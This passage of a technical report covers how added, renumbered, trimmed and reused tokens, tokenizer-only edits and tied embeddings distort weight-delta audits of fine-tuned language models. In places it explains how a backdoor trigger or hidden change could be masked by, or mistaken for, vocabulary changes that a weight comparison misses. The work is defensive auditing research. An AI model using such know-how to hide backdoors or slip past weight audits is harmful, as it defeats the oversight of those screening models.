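A row of zeros has a score of 0 whatever *h* is, and exp(0) is 1, so the divergence is log(1 + 1/*Z*). This is harmless if *Z* is large but very damaging if *Z* is tiny. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does little to keep the scores near zero, and in some models all the scores end up far below zero, which makes *Z* tiny. Hewitt's best guess is that this happens by accident during optimisation.

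In the two-token model from earlier in the report, let the output rows be (3, 0) for "apple" and (0, 4) for "pie", and let *h* be (−10, −10). The scores are −30 and −40, so the model strongly prefers "apple", and *Z* is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. If we add "tart" with a row of zeros, its score is 0, and it gets all but about one part in ten trillion of the probability, even though its row is untrained. A small random row has nearly the same effect, because its score is also close to 0 unless *h* is very long.

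If "tart" starts at the mean of the two rows, (1.5, 2), its score is −35, halfway between the others. It gets 0.7% of the probability, and the model still prefers "apple". This holds in general, because the score of the mean row is the mean of the old scores, and the exponential function curves upwards. The exponential of an average can therefore never exceed the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality):

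$$\exp(\mu\cdot h)=\exp\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j\cdot h\right)\le\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j\cdot h)=\frac Zn$$

Putting this into the formula for the divergence gives Hewitt's bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\log\!\left(1+\frac1n\right)$$

With 50,000 old tokens, the change is at most 0.00002 for any model and any preceding text made of old tokens. The bound does not apply if the input contains a new token, because the model was not trained with that token's embedding row. It also does not apply if the developer adds noise to the mean, though Hewitt found that a little noise did no harm in practice.

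If *m* new rows are all set to the mean, the same argument gives a limit of log(1 + *m*/*n*). When 16,000 rows are added to 32,000, the limit is 0.41, and the new tokens together could take up to a third of the probability. They would reach that share only if all the old tokens had equal scores, which doesn't happen in a useful model. Still, the Hugging Face documentation's statement that such rows don't affect the probabilities of generated tokens is a little too strong for a large extension.

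Hewitt demonstrated the problem on the smallest GPT-2. After the three Tolkien names mentioned earlier were added with the old default starting values, the model continued a sentence about why dogs are great with only those names. When the new rows were drawn closely around the mean, it produced an ordinary sentence. On Wikipedia text, starting the new rows at zero produced divergences above 60 for many prefixes in this model, but all values were close to zero in GPT-2-large. Hewitt then added 100 common words to each of four models and trained them for 500 steps. Averaging sped up learning in three models and made no difference in GPT-2-large, as expected from the divergences.

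Mundra and colleagues prove a related result that covers more starting values. If a new row is a weighted average of old rows, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, its score is the same weighted average of the old rows' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. A model that always picks the top-scoring token will then pick the same token as before, as long as the text so far contains only old tokens. This guarantee covers the mean of all old rows and the mean of the rows for a new token's old pieces, but not random draws or rows scaled up after averaging.

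### A comparison of more than twenty starting values

Developers want to keep the old behaviour intact, but they also want the new tokens to become useful quickly. Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA compared more than 20 methods for setting the new tokens' starting values in a Hindi extension of the company's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Only 1,569 of that model's 131,072 vocabulary entries contain characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The researchers added 25,600 Hindi tokens from another model's tokenizer, which cut the average Hindi word from 1.95 tokens to 1.25.

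After filling the new rows, they trained all the weights for 50 steps (about 420 million tokens) on equal parts of Hindi text and the model's original mixture of English, code and mathematics. The table gives the loss on Hindi text before and after this training. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Starting value | Loss before training | Loss after 50 steps |
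|---|---|---|
| Draw around the mean of all rows | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Draw around the mean of the Devanagari rows | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Weighted mean of five similar old tokens, found with another model | 8.10 | 3.22 |
| Mean of the token's old pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| The same, with embedding rows stretched | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| The same, with embedding and output rows stretched | 17.62 | 2.91 |
| Embedding rows stretched; output rows weighted by length of piece | 7.26 | 2.72 |

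The library's default did worst after 50 steps. Its starting loss on Hindi was worse than chance, since guessing evenly among all 156,672 tokens would give a loss of 11.96. Hewitt's argument helps explain this. Starting a new token's row at the mean gives that token a middling score, which translates to very little probability. This protects predictions of old tokens but raises the loss when the next token is new, as it often is in Hindi text with the extended tokenizer. The model's 25,600 new input embeddings were also practically identical.

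Averaging the rows of a token's own pieces removed most of the handicap. Rows that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the result is too short, and the stretching in the last three rows of the table corrects this. For rows of length 1 at right angles to each other, the average of two has length 0.71 and the average of three has length 0.58. Joshi and colleagues stretched the embedding rows to the median length of the model's existing Devanagari rows. Doing the same to the output rows made the starting loss much worse, probably because longer output rows produce more extreme scores.

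The default method needed about 321 steps to reach the level the best method reached in 50. On a Hindi knowledge benchmark, the best method scored 57.0 after 500 steps and the default scored 32.0. After 3,500 steps, the scores were 62.8 and 56.4. In a longer run of about 50 billion tokens, the extended model was not noticeably better at Hindi than the original model without the new tokens, scoring 63.8 against 63.6, but it needed about a third less compute to process Hindi.

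Joshi and colleagues tested one language and one model, and they caution that the differences among the best methods shrink as training goes on. Mundra and colleagues extended RoBERTa and Llama 2 to four languages and found that simple methods such as the mean do about as well as elaborate ones. The two results are compatible, despite appearing to differ, because Mundra and colleagues did not test the average of a token's own pieces.

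The main consequence for an auditor is that a competent developer has good reason to depart from the library's default, and may use different methods for the embedding and output matrices. Some newer methods don't use the old rows directly. Mehta and colleagues study one that runs the base model on the pieces of a word and looks for the layer at which the model has combined them into a representation of the whole word. The old tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and by the fifth layer the vector at "la" represents the whole name. The method converts that vector into an embedding row and an output row, using two matrices fitted on the existing vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues report gains of about 20 points over simpler starting values for several languages in non-Latin scripts. To reproduce such a row, an auditor would have to repeat the whole procedure, including choosing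 the layer and fitting the matrices.

### Three conventions for a row without a counterpart

Let *a* be an added row's starting value and *t* the change that training made to it. The auditor sees only their sum, *a* + *t*. The base model has no corresponding row, so the auditor must choose a convention for the missing values before computing a delta. There are three obvious conventions.

The auditor can *drop* the added rows and subtract only the shared ones. The result measures how the rows for tokens in both models changed. It can be compared directly with the deltas of derivatives that added no tokens, but it contains no information about the new tokens, one of which might be a backdoor's trigger.

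Another convention is to *subtract zero*, as if the base matrix had a row of zeros for each added row. The delta for an added row is then the row itself, *a* + *t*, which can be long even without training. A program that pads the smaller matrix with zeros to make the shapes match does the same thing, so an auditor may have adopted this convention without knowing it.

Finally, the auditor can *resize the base* in the same way as the developer did and subtract the result. If the auditor's starting value is *â*, the delta is

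$$e_{\text{new}}-\hat a=t+(a-\hat a)$$

When *â* equals *a*, the second term disappears and the delta is exactly the change from training, as it is for a shared row. If the auditor guesses the wrong method, the delta also includes the difference between the guessed and actual starting values, which has nothing to do with training.

In the two-token model, suppose the developer started "tart" at the mean, (1.5, 2), then trained it to (3, 3) and left the other rows alone. Dropping the row gives a delta of zero. Subtracting zero from the row gives a delta with a norm of 4.24, or 85% of the base matrix's norm of 5. Resizing the base first gives a delta of (1.5, 1), with a norm of 1.80, or 36%. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, and if a report gives only the percentage, the reader can't tell how the delta was computed.

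### An illustrative example at a realistic size

In this invented example, a base embedding matrix has 32,000 rows, each of norm 1, so the whole matrix has norm √32,000, or about 178.9. An ordinary fine-tune changes it by 0.1%, a delta of norm 0.179. The 0.1% comes from Khilar's harmless fine-tunes, where it describes body matrices of a small model, so it is only a rough guide for embeddings. A developer then adds 16,000 tokens for a new language, which is a large extension but smaller than the one Joshi and colleagues made.

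Suppose first that training has brought the new rows to the same length as the old ones. If the auditor subtracts zero, the added block has a norm of √16,000, or 126.5:

$$\frac{\sqrt{16{,}000}}{\sqrt{32{,}000}}=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\approx 71\%$$

This is about 700 times the ordinary delta. The shared rows contribute almost nothing to the total, so the norm would barely change if the developer had also hidden a backdoor in them. Even one added row, with a norm of 1, amounts to 0.56% of the base norm, more than five times the ordinary delta. A developer who adds a single marker for the start of a chat message and trains it normally could exceed a threshold that 32,000 fine-tuned rows together stay well below.

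Now suppose instead that the new rows are still at their starting values, perhaps because the developer froze the embedding matrix or because they are padding rows. If the old rows average out to a mean row of norm 0.1 and the developer used the plain mean, the added block consists of 16,000 identical copies of that row. Such a matrix has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows lie along a single direction, and its only nonzero singular value is

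$$\sqrt{16{,}000}\times 0.1\approx 12.6$$

The block's norm is also 12.6, which is 7.1% of the base norm and about 70 times the ordinary delta. An auditor who treats a strong change along one direction as a sign of a backdoor would find a clear example here, but the direction is only the average of the base model's rows.

Other starting values produce different patterns. The next table assumes vectors of *d* = 2,500 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives rows an expected length of about 0.02 × √2,500 = 1. In every line, the 16,000 added rows are untrained and the auditor subtracts zero from them.

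| Starting value | Length of each row | Norm of the block, as share of base norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.02 | 1 | 71% | about 3.5 |
| Mean of all rows | 0.1 | 7.1% | 12.6 |
| Draw around the mean, covariance × 0.00001 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 12.6 |
| Draw around the mean, full covariance | 1 | 71% | at least 12.6 |
| Mean of two old pieces at right angles | 0.71 | 50% | depends on the pieces |

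The noise rows are as long as trained rows and give the same 71%, so under this convention the norm can't distinguish an extension that had months of training from one that had none. The noise is small in each coordinate, but it adds up across coordinates. A standard deviation of 0.02 is realistic. *Kronecker Embeddings* documents the training of a 138-million-parameter model in which the standard deviation of the embedding entries rose from 0.020 at the start to 0.026 at the end, so the trained matrix was only about 30% larger than its initial noise.

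The noise block has ten times the norm of the mean block, but its largest singular value is less than a third as big, because its random rows are spread over all 2,500 directions. A screen would therefore rank the noise block higher if it used the total norm, but the mean block higher if it used the largest singular value.

### How long the mean row is in real models

The norm of 0.1 for the mean row was an assumption. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports the norm of the mean embedding row in six public models. Four of the norms are between 0.19 and 0.35, but SmolLM2-135M's is 2.18 and GPT-OSS-120B's is 21.99. With 16,000 untrained copies of the mean row, the resulting singular value would be about 2,780 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 24 for Qwen3-32B.

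How much the copies would distort a relative delta depends on both these norms and the length of the ordinary rows. The distortion can be estimated from the cosines. The average inner product over all pairs of rows is the squared norm of the mean row, ‖μ‖². If all rows have length ℓ, the average cosine *c* is therefore ‖μ‖²/ℓ², and the mean row is √*c* times as long as an ordinary row. The last two columns below use this formula and again assume that the added block has half as many rows as the base matrix.

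| Model | Norm of mean row | Average cosine | Mean row relative to an ordinary row | Untrained block, as share of base norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 7% |

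On this estimate, GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary rows are probably long too, at nearly 100 each, so its very long mean row does not make it an outlier. *Kronecker Embeddings* treats the large norm as a sign that the rows share a common direction to an extreme degree, but offers no definite explanation for it. The low cosine suggests that much of the norm comes from the scale of the rows. The estimate has weaknesses, since real rows differ in length, a few very long ones could dominate the mean, and the published cosines have only two decimals. Still, it gives a practical reason to express the delta of a vocabulary matrix relative to that matrix's own norm, because an absolute threshold that suits Qwen3-32B would be useless for GPT-OSS-120B.

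The assumed ratio of 0.1 is at the low end. In SmolLM2-135M, added rows set to the mean would produce a difference of almost half the base norm before any training.

### What resizing the base first can correct

If the developer set the added rows to the plain mean of the existing rows, as torchtune does, the auditor can compute the same mean from the public weights and fill the added rows with it when resizing the base. This removes the whole rank-one block, and untrained rows then have a delta of zero, apart from rounding. The auditor can also recover the starting values if the developer set each new row to the mean of the rows for its old pieces. To do this, the auditor runs the new token's text through the base tokenizer, keeping any leading space, and averages the rows it selects.

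Random starting values are harder to reproduce, because the auditor would need the developer's random seed and probably the same version of the software. In the illustrative example, the old rows lie at an average squared distance of 0.99 from their mean. With the covariance scaled by 0.00001, each new row strays from the mean by about 0.003, which is negligible for one row. But for 16,000 untrained rows, subtracting the plain mean leaves a delta of norm 0.40, about twice that of the ordinary fine-tune. If the auditor resizes the base by calling the library's function again, it draws fresh rows with another seed and the norm rises to 0.56, because the two sets of random errors add up.

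With the full covariance, subtracting a second random draw would be a serious mistake, because each pair of unrelated rows would differ by about 1.4 and the delta would be 99.5% of the base norm, compared with 71% for subtracting zero. An auditor who can't reproduce the random starting values should subtract their known centre, which is the mean row for a draw around the mean and zero for plain noise.

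A wrong guess about how the new rows were initialized causes a similar error. If the developer started each new row at the average of two old pieces' rows and the auditor subtracts the mean of all rows, the untrained rows show a false delta of about 50%. The auditor can often test the guess, though training makes the evidence less clear. Untrained rows that started at the mean are nearly identical to one another, and those that started from their pieces match averages the auditor can compute.

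For rows that have trained for a long time, the choice of starting value hardly matters. In the example, trained rows of length 1 give a delta of 71% of the base norm when the auditor subtracts zero and about 70% when the auditor subtracts the mean row, because the mean row's length is only 0.1. Training has produced most of such a row's length, as it must for the token to acquire its own meaning. Resizing the base first therefore removes the differences from padding rows and unused special tokens, but a well-trained language extension will still produce a very large difference under any convention that keeps the added rows.

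## Renumbered, trimmed and replaced vocabularies

Unlike an added row, a reordered row still has a counterpart in the base model, but under a different number. Subtracting rows with the same number can then give a delta larger than the base matrix, as in the exchange of "apple" and "pie".

### Why renumbering leaves behaviour unchanged

Let the base model's tokens have the IDs 0 to *n* − 1, since real tokenizers count from zero. A derivative moves the token with ID *i* to ID π(*i*), where π is a permutation, a rule that uses every number exactly once. If *E* and *U* are the base's embedding and output matrices, the developer moves their rows in the same way:

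$$E'_{\pi(i)}=E_i,\qquad U'_{\pi(i)}=U_i$$

In matrix form this is *E*′ = *PE* and *U*′ = *PU*, where *P* has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

Now follow a text through the derivative. Its tokenizer cuts the text into the same pieces as before, but gives π(*i*) wherever the base tokenizer gave *i*. The model looks up row π(*i*) of *E*′, which is row *i* of *E*, so the same vectors enter the transformer body in the same order. The body has not changed and never receives the IDs, so it produces the same final vector *h*. The score at the new ID is then

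$$s'_{\pi(i)}=U'_{\pi(i)}\cdot h=U_i\cdot h=s_i$$

The sum that turns scores into probabilities has the same *n* terms in a different order, so every token keeps its probability. The tokenizer decodes π(*i*) to the text that *i* stood for before the renumbering, so the same reasoning applies to each later token. The two models therefore give every continuation the same probability, apart from tiny rounding differences caused by adding the terms in a different order.

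*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) states this result as a lemma in an argument about models trained on reversed text. The lemma's formula multiplies the output matrix by the permutation on the right, which fits a matrix with one column per token. The matrix here has one row per token, so the permutation goes on the left.

The proof requires the developer to renumber everything that refers to tokens by ID, including settings outside the tokenizer, such as the ID of the token that ends text generation. If the developer permutes the matrices but doesn't renumber the tokenizer, the derivative model will produce nonsense.

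### Three tokens in a new order

Suppose the base has the rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "fish", and the derivative stores them in the order "dog", "fish", "cat". Subtracting row by row gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The delta's squared entries add up to 4, so its norm is 2. The base matrix also has norm 2, so the apparent change is 100%. Matching each token with itself gives a delta of zero.

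The singular values of this delta are 1.73 and 1, so it has two directions. Exchanging two tokens' rows, as in the earlier example with "apple" and "pie", always gives only one direction, because the two affected rows of the delta are the same vector with opposite signs. Larger reshuffles can produce many directions, so an auditor cannot recognise renumbering by a fixed pattern of singular values. But in a pure renumbering, each embedding row is added once and subtracted once, so each column of the delta sums to zero, as it does here.

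For two rows *a* and *b* of equal norm *r* and cosine *c*, the size of the difference is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{r^2+r^2-2r^2c}=r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

Unrelated rows have a cosine near 0 and differ by about 1.41*r*. Rows with a cosine of 0.5 differ by *r*, and identical rows do not differ at all. The squares of these differences add up over the matrix. If all rows have the same norm and a share *f* of them face the wrong token, with average cosine *c̄*, then

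$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}=\sqrt{2f(1-\bar c)}$$

For a random renumbering of the whole vocabulary, *f* is close to 1 and *c̄* is roughly the model's average cosine between rows. With the averages from *Kronecker Embeddings*, the formula gives 105% for SmolLM2-135M, 132% for Llama-3.2-1B and 141% for DeepSeek-V3-Base. SmolLM2's figure is lowest because its rows share a large component, which subtraction cancels.

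### Insertions at the front and gaps in the middle

Inserting a token at the start of a vocabulary misaligns every token after it, even if the old tokens keep their order and their original vectors. Suppose the base lists "cat", "dog" and "fish", and the derivative lists "bird", "cat", "dog" and "fish". A program that cuts the derivative to its first three rows to match the base compares "bird" with "cat", "cat" with "dog", and "dog" with "fish".

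In a matrix of 32,000 unrelated rows of norm 1, inserting one token at the front gives a delta of about 141%. Adding it at the end gives a delta of zero if the program drops the extra row, or 0.56% if it treats the missing base row as zeros. Inserting the token 99% of the way down still shifts the last 320 rows and gives a delta of 14%, which is 140 times the 0.1% used earlier for an ordinary fine-tune.

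Extending a vocabulary can insert new tokens near the front, as may have happened with Mistral-7B-v0.3. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* describes the model as version 0.2 with the vocabulary extended to 32,768, which an auditor might take to mean that the new tokens come last. However, a developer's printout in a Hugging Face thread about Mistral's version 3 tokenizer shows the marker that opens an instruction at ID 3, immediately after the first few special tokens. If the older tokenizer used ID 3 for something else, that token moved, and probably everything after it did too.

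Trimming shifts rows in the opposite direction. It can save developers substantial memory. Qwen2.5-7B, whose files are in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, has separate embedding and output matrices. Each token takes up 3,584 two-byte numbers in each matrix, or 14,336 bytes in both matrices together. Removing 100,000 tokens would save about 1.4 of the model's 15.2 gigabytes.

If the developer then closes the gaps, each remaining token moves up by the number of removed tokens that preceded it. When the removed tokens are scattered through the list and make up a third of it, the first gap will probably come within a few rows of the start, so almost every remaining row is misaligned. If the removed tokens all come from the end, the remaining rows keep their positions.

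Unlike pure renumbering, trimming can slightly alter the model's behaviour. If a text contains none of the removed tokens, the remaining tokens keep their scores, but the softmax denominator shrinks. If the base gave the removed tokens a total probability of *q*, every other probability rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*). If a text does contain a removed token, the tokenizer now splits it into smaller tokens. Neither effect appears in the matched delta, which is zero for the shared rows if the developer has not trained them.

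### Replacing the whole tokenizer

Some developers discard the old vocabulary altogether. Some do this to represent text in fewer tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, uses 3.95 times as many tokens for Armenian text as for English text of the same size in bytes. Others do it for distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's probabilities. Matching the probabilities token by token is much easier if both models use the same tokens.

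In *TokAlign*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2025) gave Pythia models the vocabularies of four other model families. They first tokenized a mixture of multilingual text, code and mathematics with both the old and the new tokenizer. From the two sequences, they computed a vector for each token that reflects which other tokens often occur near it. They then gave each new token the rows in the vocabulary matrices that belonged to the old token with the most similar vector, while tokens in both vocabularies kept their own rows. They trained only these matrices for the first half of the training steps and all the weights for the second half. After 5,000 steps, the models had recovered 98% of their original benchmark performance on average.

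Pythia's own vocabulary has about 50,300 tokens. The overlap with the new vocabularies was small:

| New vocabulary | Tokens | Overlap with Pythia's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 256,000 | 6.23% |
| Qwen2 | 152,100 | 26.92% |
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 28.10% |
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 32.85% |

If these are shares of the new vocabulary, the Llama 3 version has about 42,000 shared rows and 86,000 added ones, and the Gemma version has about 16,000 shared rows and 240,000 added ones. Subtracting by row number would mostly compare unrelated tokens. Matching rows by token would correct the comparison for the shared rows, but leave more than nine-tenths of the Gemma version's matrix without a counterpart.

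Before training, all of Gemma's 256,000 rows are copies of Pythia's 50,300, so each old row appears about five times on average. An auditor could in principle trace the copies by their values, but this would only identify where the rows came from. A new token that starts with a similar old token's row is still a different token, so after training the difference between the two rows includes the changes needed to represent the new token.

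Replacing a model's vocabulary takes less training than it used to. In *TokAlign++*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat the old and new vocabularies as two languages and use a method for building bilingual dictionaries to pair their tokens. They report that as few as 1,000 training steps can restore the model's original performance. Auditors are therefore likely to see more derivatives whose vocabulary has little in common with the base's.

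### Rows that no token uses

Two models can also have identical vocabularies and matrices of different sizes. Qwen2.5-7B's configuration file gives a vocabulary size of 152,064, which is the number of rows in each vocabulary matrix. Its tokenizer configuration lists 22 control tokens, which mark such things as the end of a document or a turn in a chat, and gives the last of them the ID 151,664. Qwen's *Key Concepts* counts another 151,643 ordinary tokens, which makes 151,665 in total. The other 399 rows are padding:

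$$152{,}064-(151{,}643+22)=399$$

The same documentation elsewhere gives a total of 151,646, apparently left over from before Qwen2.5 added control tokens. An auditor should take the count from the model's own files.

The amount of padding can vary within a model family. In *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?*, a thread about an earlier Qwen generation, Mikasaka asked why the largest model had 152,064 rows and smaller ones had 151,936. A Qwen developer replied that the vocabularies were the same, and that larger models need padding because they are trained across many devices. In *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding*, yinanxu asked about 85 surplus rows in the original Qwen and was told that they were there for speed and that the model does not use them.

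Fine-tuning software may cut these rows off. In *Size mismatch*, neighborwang tried to merge a fine-tune with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and got an error because the fine-tune's embedding matrix had 151,665 rows and the base's had 152,064. A Qwen developer suggested padding the smaller matrix or truncating the larger one.

For merging, both remedies produce matrices that fit, but for a weight comparison they are not equivalent. Truncating the base removes only the 399 rows without tokens, and every real token still lines up. Padding the derivative with zeros puts the base's padding rows into the delta. If those rows are as long as the others, they contribute

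$$\sqrt{\frac{399}{152{,}064}}\approx 5.1\%$$

of the base norm. This is about 50 times the delta of an ordinary fine-tune, and it comes entirely from rows that no text can select. Truncation would be wrong, though, if the developer had assigned new tokens to some of the last rows. The auditor should check the tokenizer before discarding them.

### New tokens under old IDs

Some developers add padding rows partly so that others can assign new tokens to them. In *Why is config.vocab_size != tokenizer.vocab_size?*, Qubitium asked about a model with 100,352 rows and 100,277 tokens. One of the model's developers replied that the padding speeds up computation and leaves space for people who want to fine-tune the model with extra special tokens. The model can take 75 of these before the matrix has to grow.

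Developers also give new tokens the IDs of old ones. In *Why change the configuration of the tokenizer?*, Lingrui noticed that a distilled model from DeepSeek had replaced tokens whose IDs Qwen2.5-Instruct already used. A DeepSeek developer explained that Qwen reserves those tokens for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, and that DeepSeek had replaced them with tokens for its reasoning model. According to its documentation, Qwen has 11 vision tokens. If a developer replaced all of them and the new rows were unrelated to the old ones, the delta would be about 1.2% of the base norm in a matrix with 152,064 rows.

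*AdaptiVocab* (Nakash, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of reuse the basis of a general method. To process specialised English text with fewer tokens, it replaces tokens that rarely occur in a field with phrases that are common there. For example, a model for the history of physics might gain a single token for "special relativity", which the old tokenizer splits into "special", "rel" and "ativity".

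The program scores each candidate phrase by multiplying its frequency by its length in old tokens. It then deletes the old token that is least frequent in the texts and gives its ID to the highest-scoring phrase. Next it lowers the scores of overlapping phrases, such as "the special", because the new token already provides some of the savings they would. It repeats this 10,000 times by default. Most of the deleted tokens never occurred in the specialised texts, and many were words in other languages.

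The program replaced about 30% of the 32,768 tokens in the vocabulary of Mistral-7B-v0.3, the main test model. Each new token's rows start as weighted averages of the rows for its old pieces, and training then adjusts both vocabulary matrices and the first and last layers. Training takes four hours on one GPU. In three subject areas, input texts needed 22.9 to 27.9% fewer tokens, and human judges rated the output as equal to the original model's in most comparisons.

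The matrices before and after the replacement both have 32,768 rows, so a program can subtract them without an error, and the change can't be detected by counting rows. Spot checks are also likely to miss it, because the other 22,768 tokens keep their IDs. Reused IDs are therefore the hardest of these changes to notice. A complete renumbering also preserves the shape, but it makes nearly every row wrong and produces a delta too large for a normal fine-tune.

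Reusing token IDs can produce a delta of almost any size. If new and old rows are unrelated and equally long, replacing 10,000 of 32,768 rows gives a relative delta of 78%, while replacing one gives 0.8%. A developer who reuses one rare token's ID for a chat marker causes a moderate delta confined to one row. A backdoor triggered by a rare word might look much the same, since training would change that word's row more than others. An auditor who labels the rows with the base tokenizer would report the replaced token as the suspected trigger, although the derivative's vocabulary no longer contains it.

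When a new token has replaced a removed one at the same row number, reordering the rows cannot bring their delta to zero. Matching rows by token reveals the replacement, and the auditor should not subtract the two rows. If the developer trained the new token starting from the old row, the difference does record training, but the starting point was the embedding of a token with another meaning.

The table compares the main cases for a base matrix with 32,000 unrelated rows of norm 1, assuming no further training and a program that cuts the longer matrix to fit.

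| Change | Do the shapes agree? | Delta by row number | Tokens without a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens exchange IDs | yes | 1.1% | none |
| Random renumbering of all tokens | yes | 141% | none |
| One token inserted at the front | no | 141% | 1 added |
| One token removed halfway down, gap closed | no | 100% | 1 removed |
| Padding rows cut from the end | no | 0% | none |
| One ID reused for a new token | yes | 0.8% | 1 added, 1 removed |
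| 10,000 IDs reused for new tokens | yes | 79% | 10,000 added, 10,000 removed |

### A delta of zero with different behaviour

A developer can also change the tokenizer and leave the weights alone. Subtracting by row number then gives exactly zero for every matrix, but the model can behave differently because the weights process only IDs and vectors, and the tokenizer determines how text is converted to IDs and back.

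If the IDs of "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the three-token model's tokenizer but its matrices stay the same, the word "cat" selects the row (0, 1), which the model learned for "dog". A larger model with the same swap, if asked what noise a cat makes, would receive the IDs of a question about dogs and would probably answer that it barks. Subtracting by row number gives zero and misses the change. If the auditor instead matches rows by token, using each model's own tokenizer, "cat" and "dog" are each compared with the other's vector, and the delta has norm 2, as large as that of the whole base matrix. That delta shows that something is wrong, and comparing the two tokenizers then shows that only the labels moved.

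Other tokenizer changes leave even the matched delta at zero. A tokenizer has rules for joining small pieces into larger ones, and a developer can change those rules without changing any ID. If the tokenizer starts splitting "fish" into "f" and "ish", the model uses the rows for those two tokens instead, and the row for "fish" is left unused and unchanged.

The settings stored beside the tokenizer also affect a model's output. Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer configuration contains the template that formats a conversation as a single text, including a default instruction that tells the model it is a helpful assistant. Qwen's documentation gives a longer default, which also tells the model its name and who created it. A developer could replace the instruction, or change the token ID at which generation stops, without changing any weights.

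Such changes can be accidental. In a Hugging Face thread, a user reported that the configuration of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B named a tokenizer class meant for Llama models, and that the software then turned IDs back into text incorrectly. The error was in a setting, so subtracting the weights could not have revealed it.

An auditor therefore has to compare the vocabulary, the joining rules, the special tokens, the conversation template and the stopping IDs along with the weights. For a method like AdaptiVocab, the auditor also has to compare code, because Nakash and colleagues run the original tokenizer first, then break up deleted tokens and merge others into the new phrases. A developer could publish the original tokenizer files unchanged and put the new vocabulary in a separate program, and comparing the standard files would then show no difference either.

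## Tied and untied embeddings

Even after an auditor has matched every row to its token, the rows for tokens that never occurred in the training text can have nonzero deltas. How far these rows move depends on whether the model has tied embeddings and on the optimiser, the rule that turns each step's gradient into a change in the weights.

### The gradient for an output row

At each position in a text, training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, *t*. With the scores *s*ⱼ = *U*ⱼ · *h* from earlier, the loss at that position is

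$$L=-\log p_t=-s_t+\log\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(s_k)$$

If *s*ⱼ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate exp(*s*ⱼ) divided by the sum, which is just *p*ⱼ. The first term falls at a rate of 1 if *j* is the correct token and otherwise stays the same. The score itself changes with the row *U*ⱼ at the rate *h*. Multiplying the rates gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U_j}=\left(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=t]\right)h$$

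where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

Training moves weights against the gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards *h*, and every other row moves away from *h* in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. No probability is exactly zero, so each step pushes on all *n* rows, including rows for scripts that the text doesn't contain and, unless the training code excludes them, padding rows.

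Land and Bartolo (2024) used this push in *Fishing for Magikarp* to find tokens that a model had hardly seen in training. The output row of a token that is never the correct answer only moves away from *h*, so the rows of such tokens end up pointing in similar directions. They averaged the output rows of some tokens known to be unused, then looked for other rows close to that average.

### The gradient for an embedding row, and for a tied one

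An embedding row affects the loss only at positions where its token occurs. If *x*ₘ is the token at position *m* and *v*ₘ is the vector that enters the transformer body there, the gradient for row *k* of an untied embedding matrix is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_k}=\sum_{m:\,x_m=k}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m}$$

In an untied model, the gradient of a token's input embedding row is a sum over the positions where the token appears, so it is zero if the token is absent from the text. The token's output row still gets a gradient, because the softmax includes every token in the vocabulary. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* derives the same contrast for an older kind of network and points out that an untied model updates the input embedding rows of rare words only a few times.

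In untied models, Land and Bartolo could therefore use the length of a token's embedding row as a second sign that the token was neglected. They checked this indicator on OLMo v1.7 7B, an open model with public training data. When they prompted the model to repeat each of 49,575 tokens, it gave 191 of them a probability below 1%. Of these 191, 175 were among the 2% of tokens that the indicator ranked as most suspicious. An auditor can also use row length to estimate which rows of a derivative received much training.

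With tied embeddings, one row *W*ⱼ has both jobs and receives both gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}=\left(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=t]\right)h+\sum_{m:\,x_m=j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m}$$

Suppose a developer adds the three Tolkien names from earlier and fine-tunes on English fiction. In an untied model, the embedding rows for Thai tokens get no gradient, and only their output rows change. In a tied model, each Thai token has a single row for both input and output. That row gets a gradient at every step, which also changes the model's input vectors for any Thai text it is later given.

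The output role appears to dominate in a tied matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* describes a tied OLMo-1B in which output gradients made up about 70% of the gradient norm over the first 1,000 training steps. After alignment with the best linear map, a fully trained tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the output matrix of an untied OLMo-1B and 0.53 with its embedding matrix. These figures come from training from scratch, with one run per setting, so the proportions may differ in a fine-tune.

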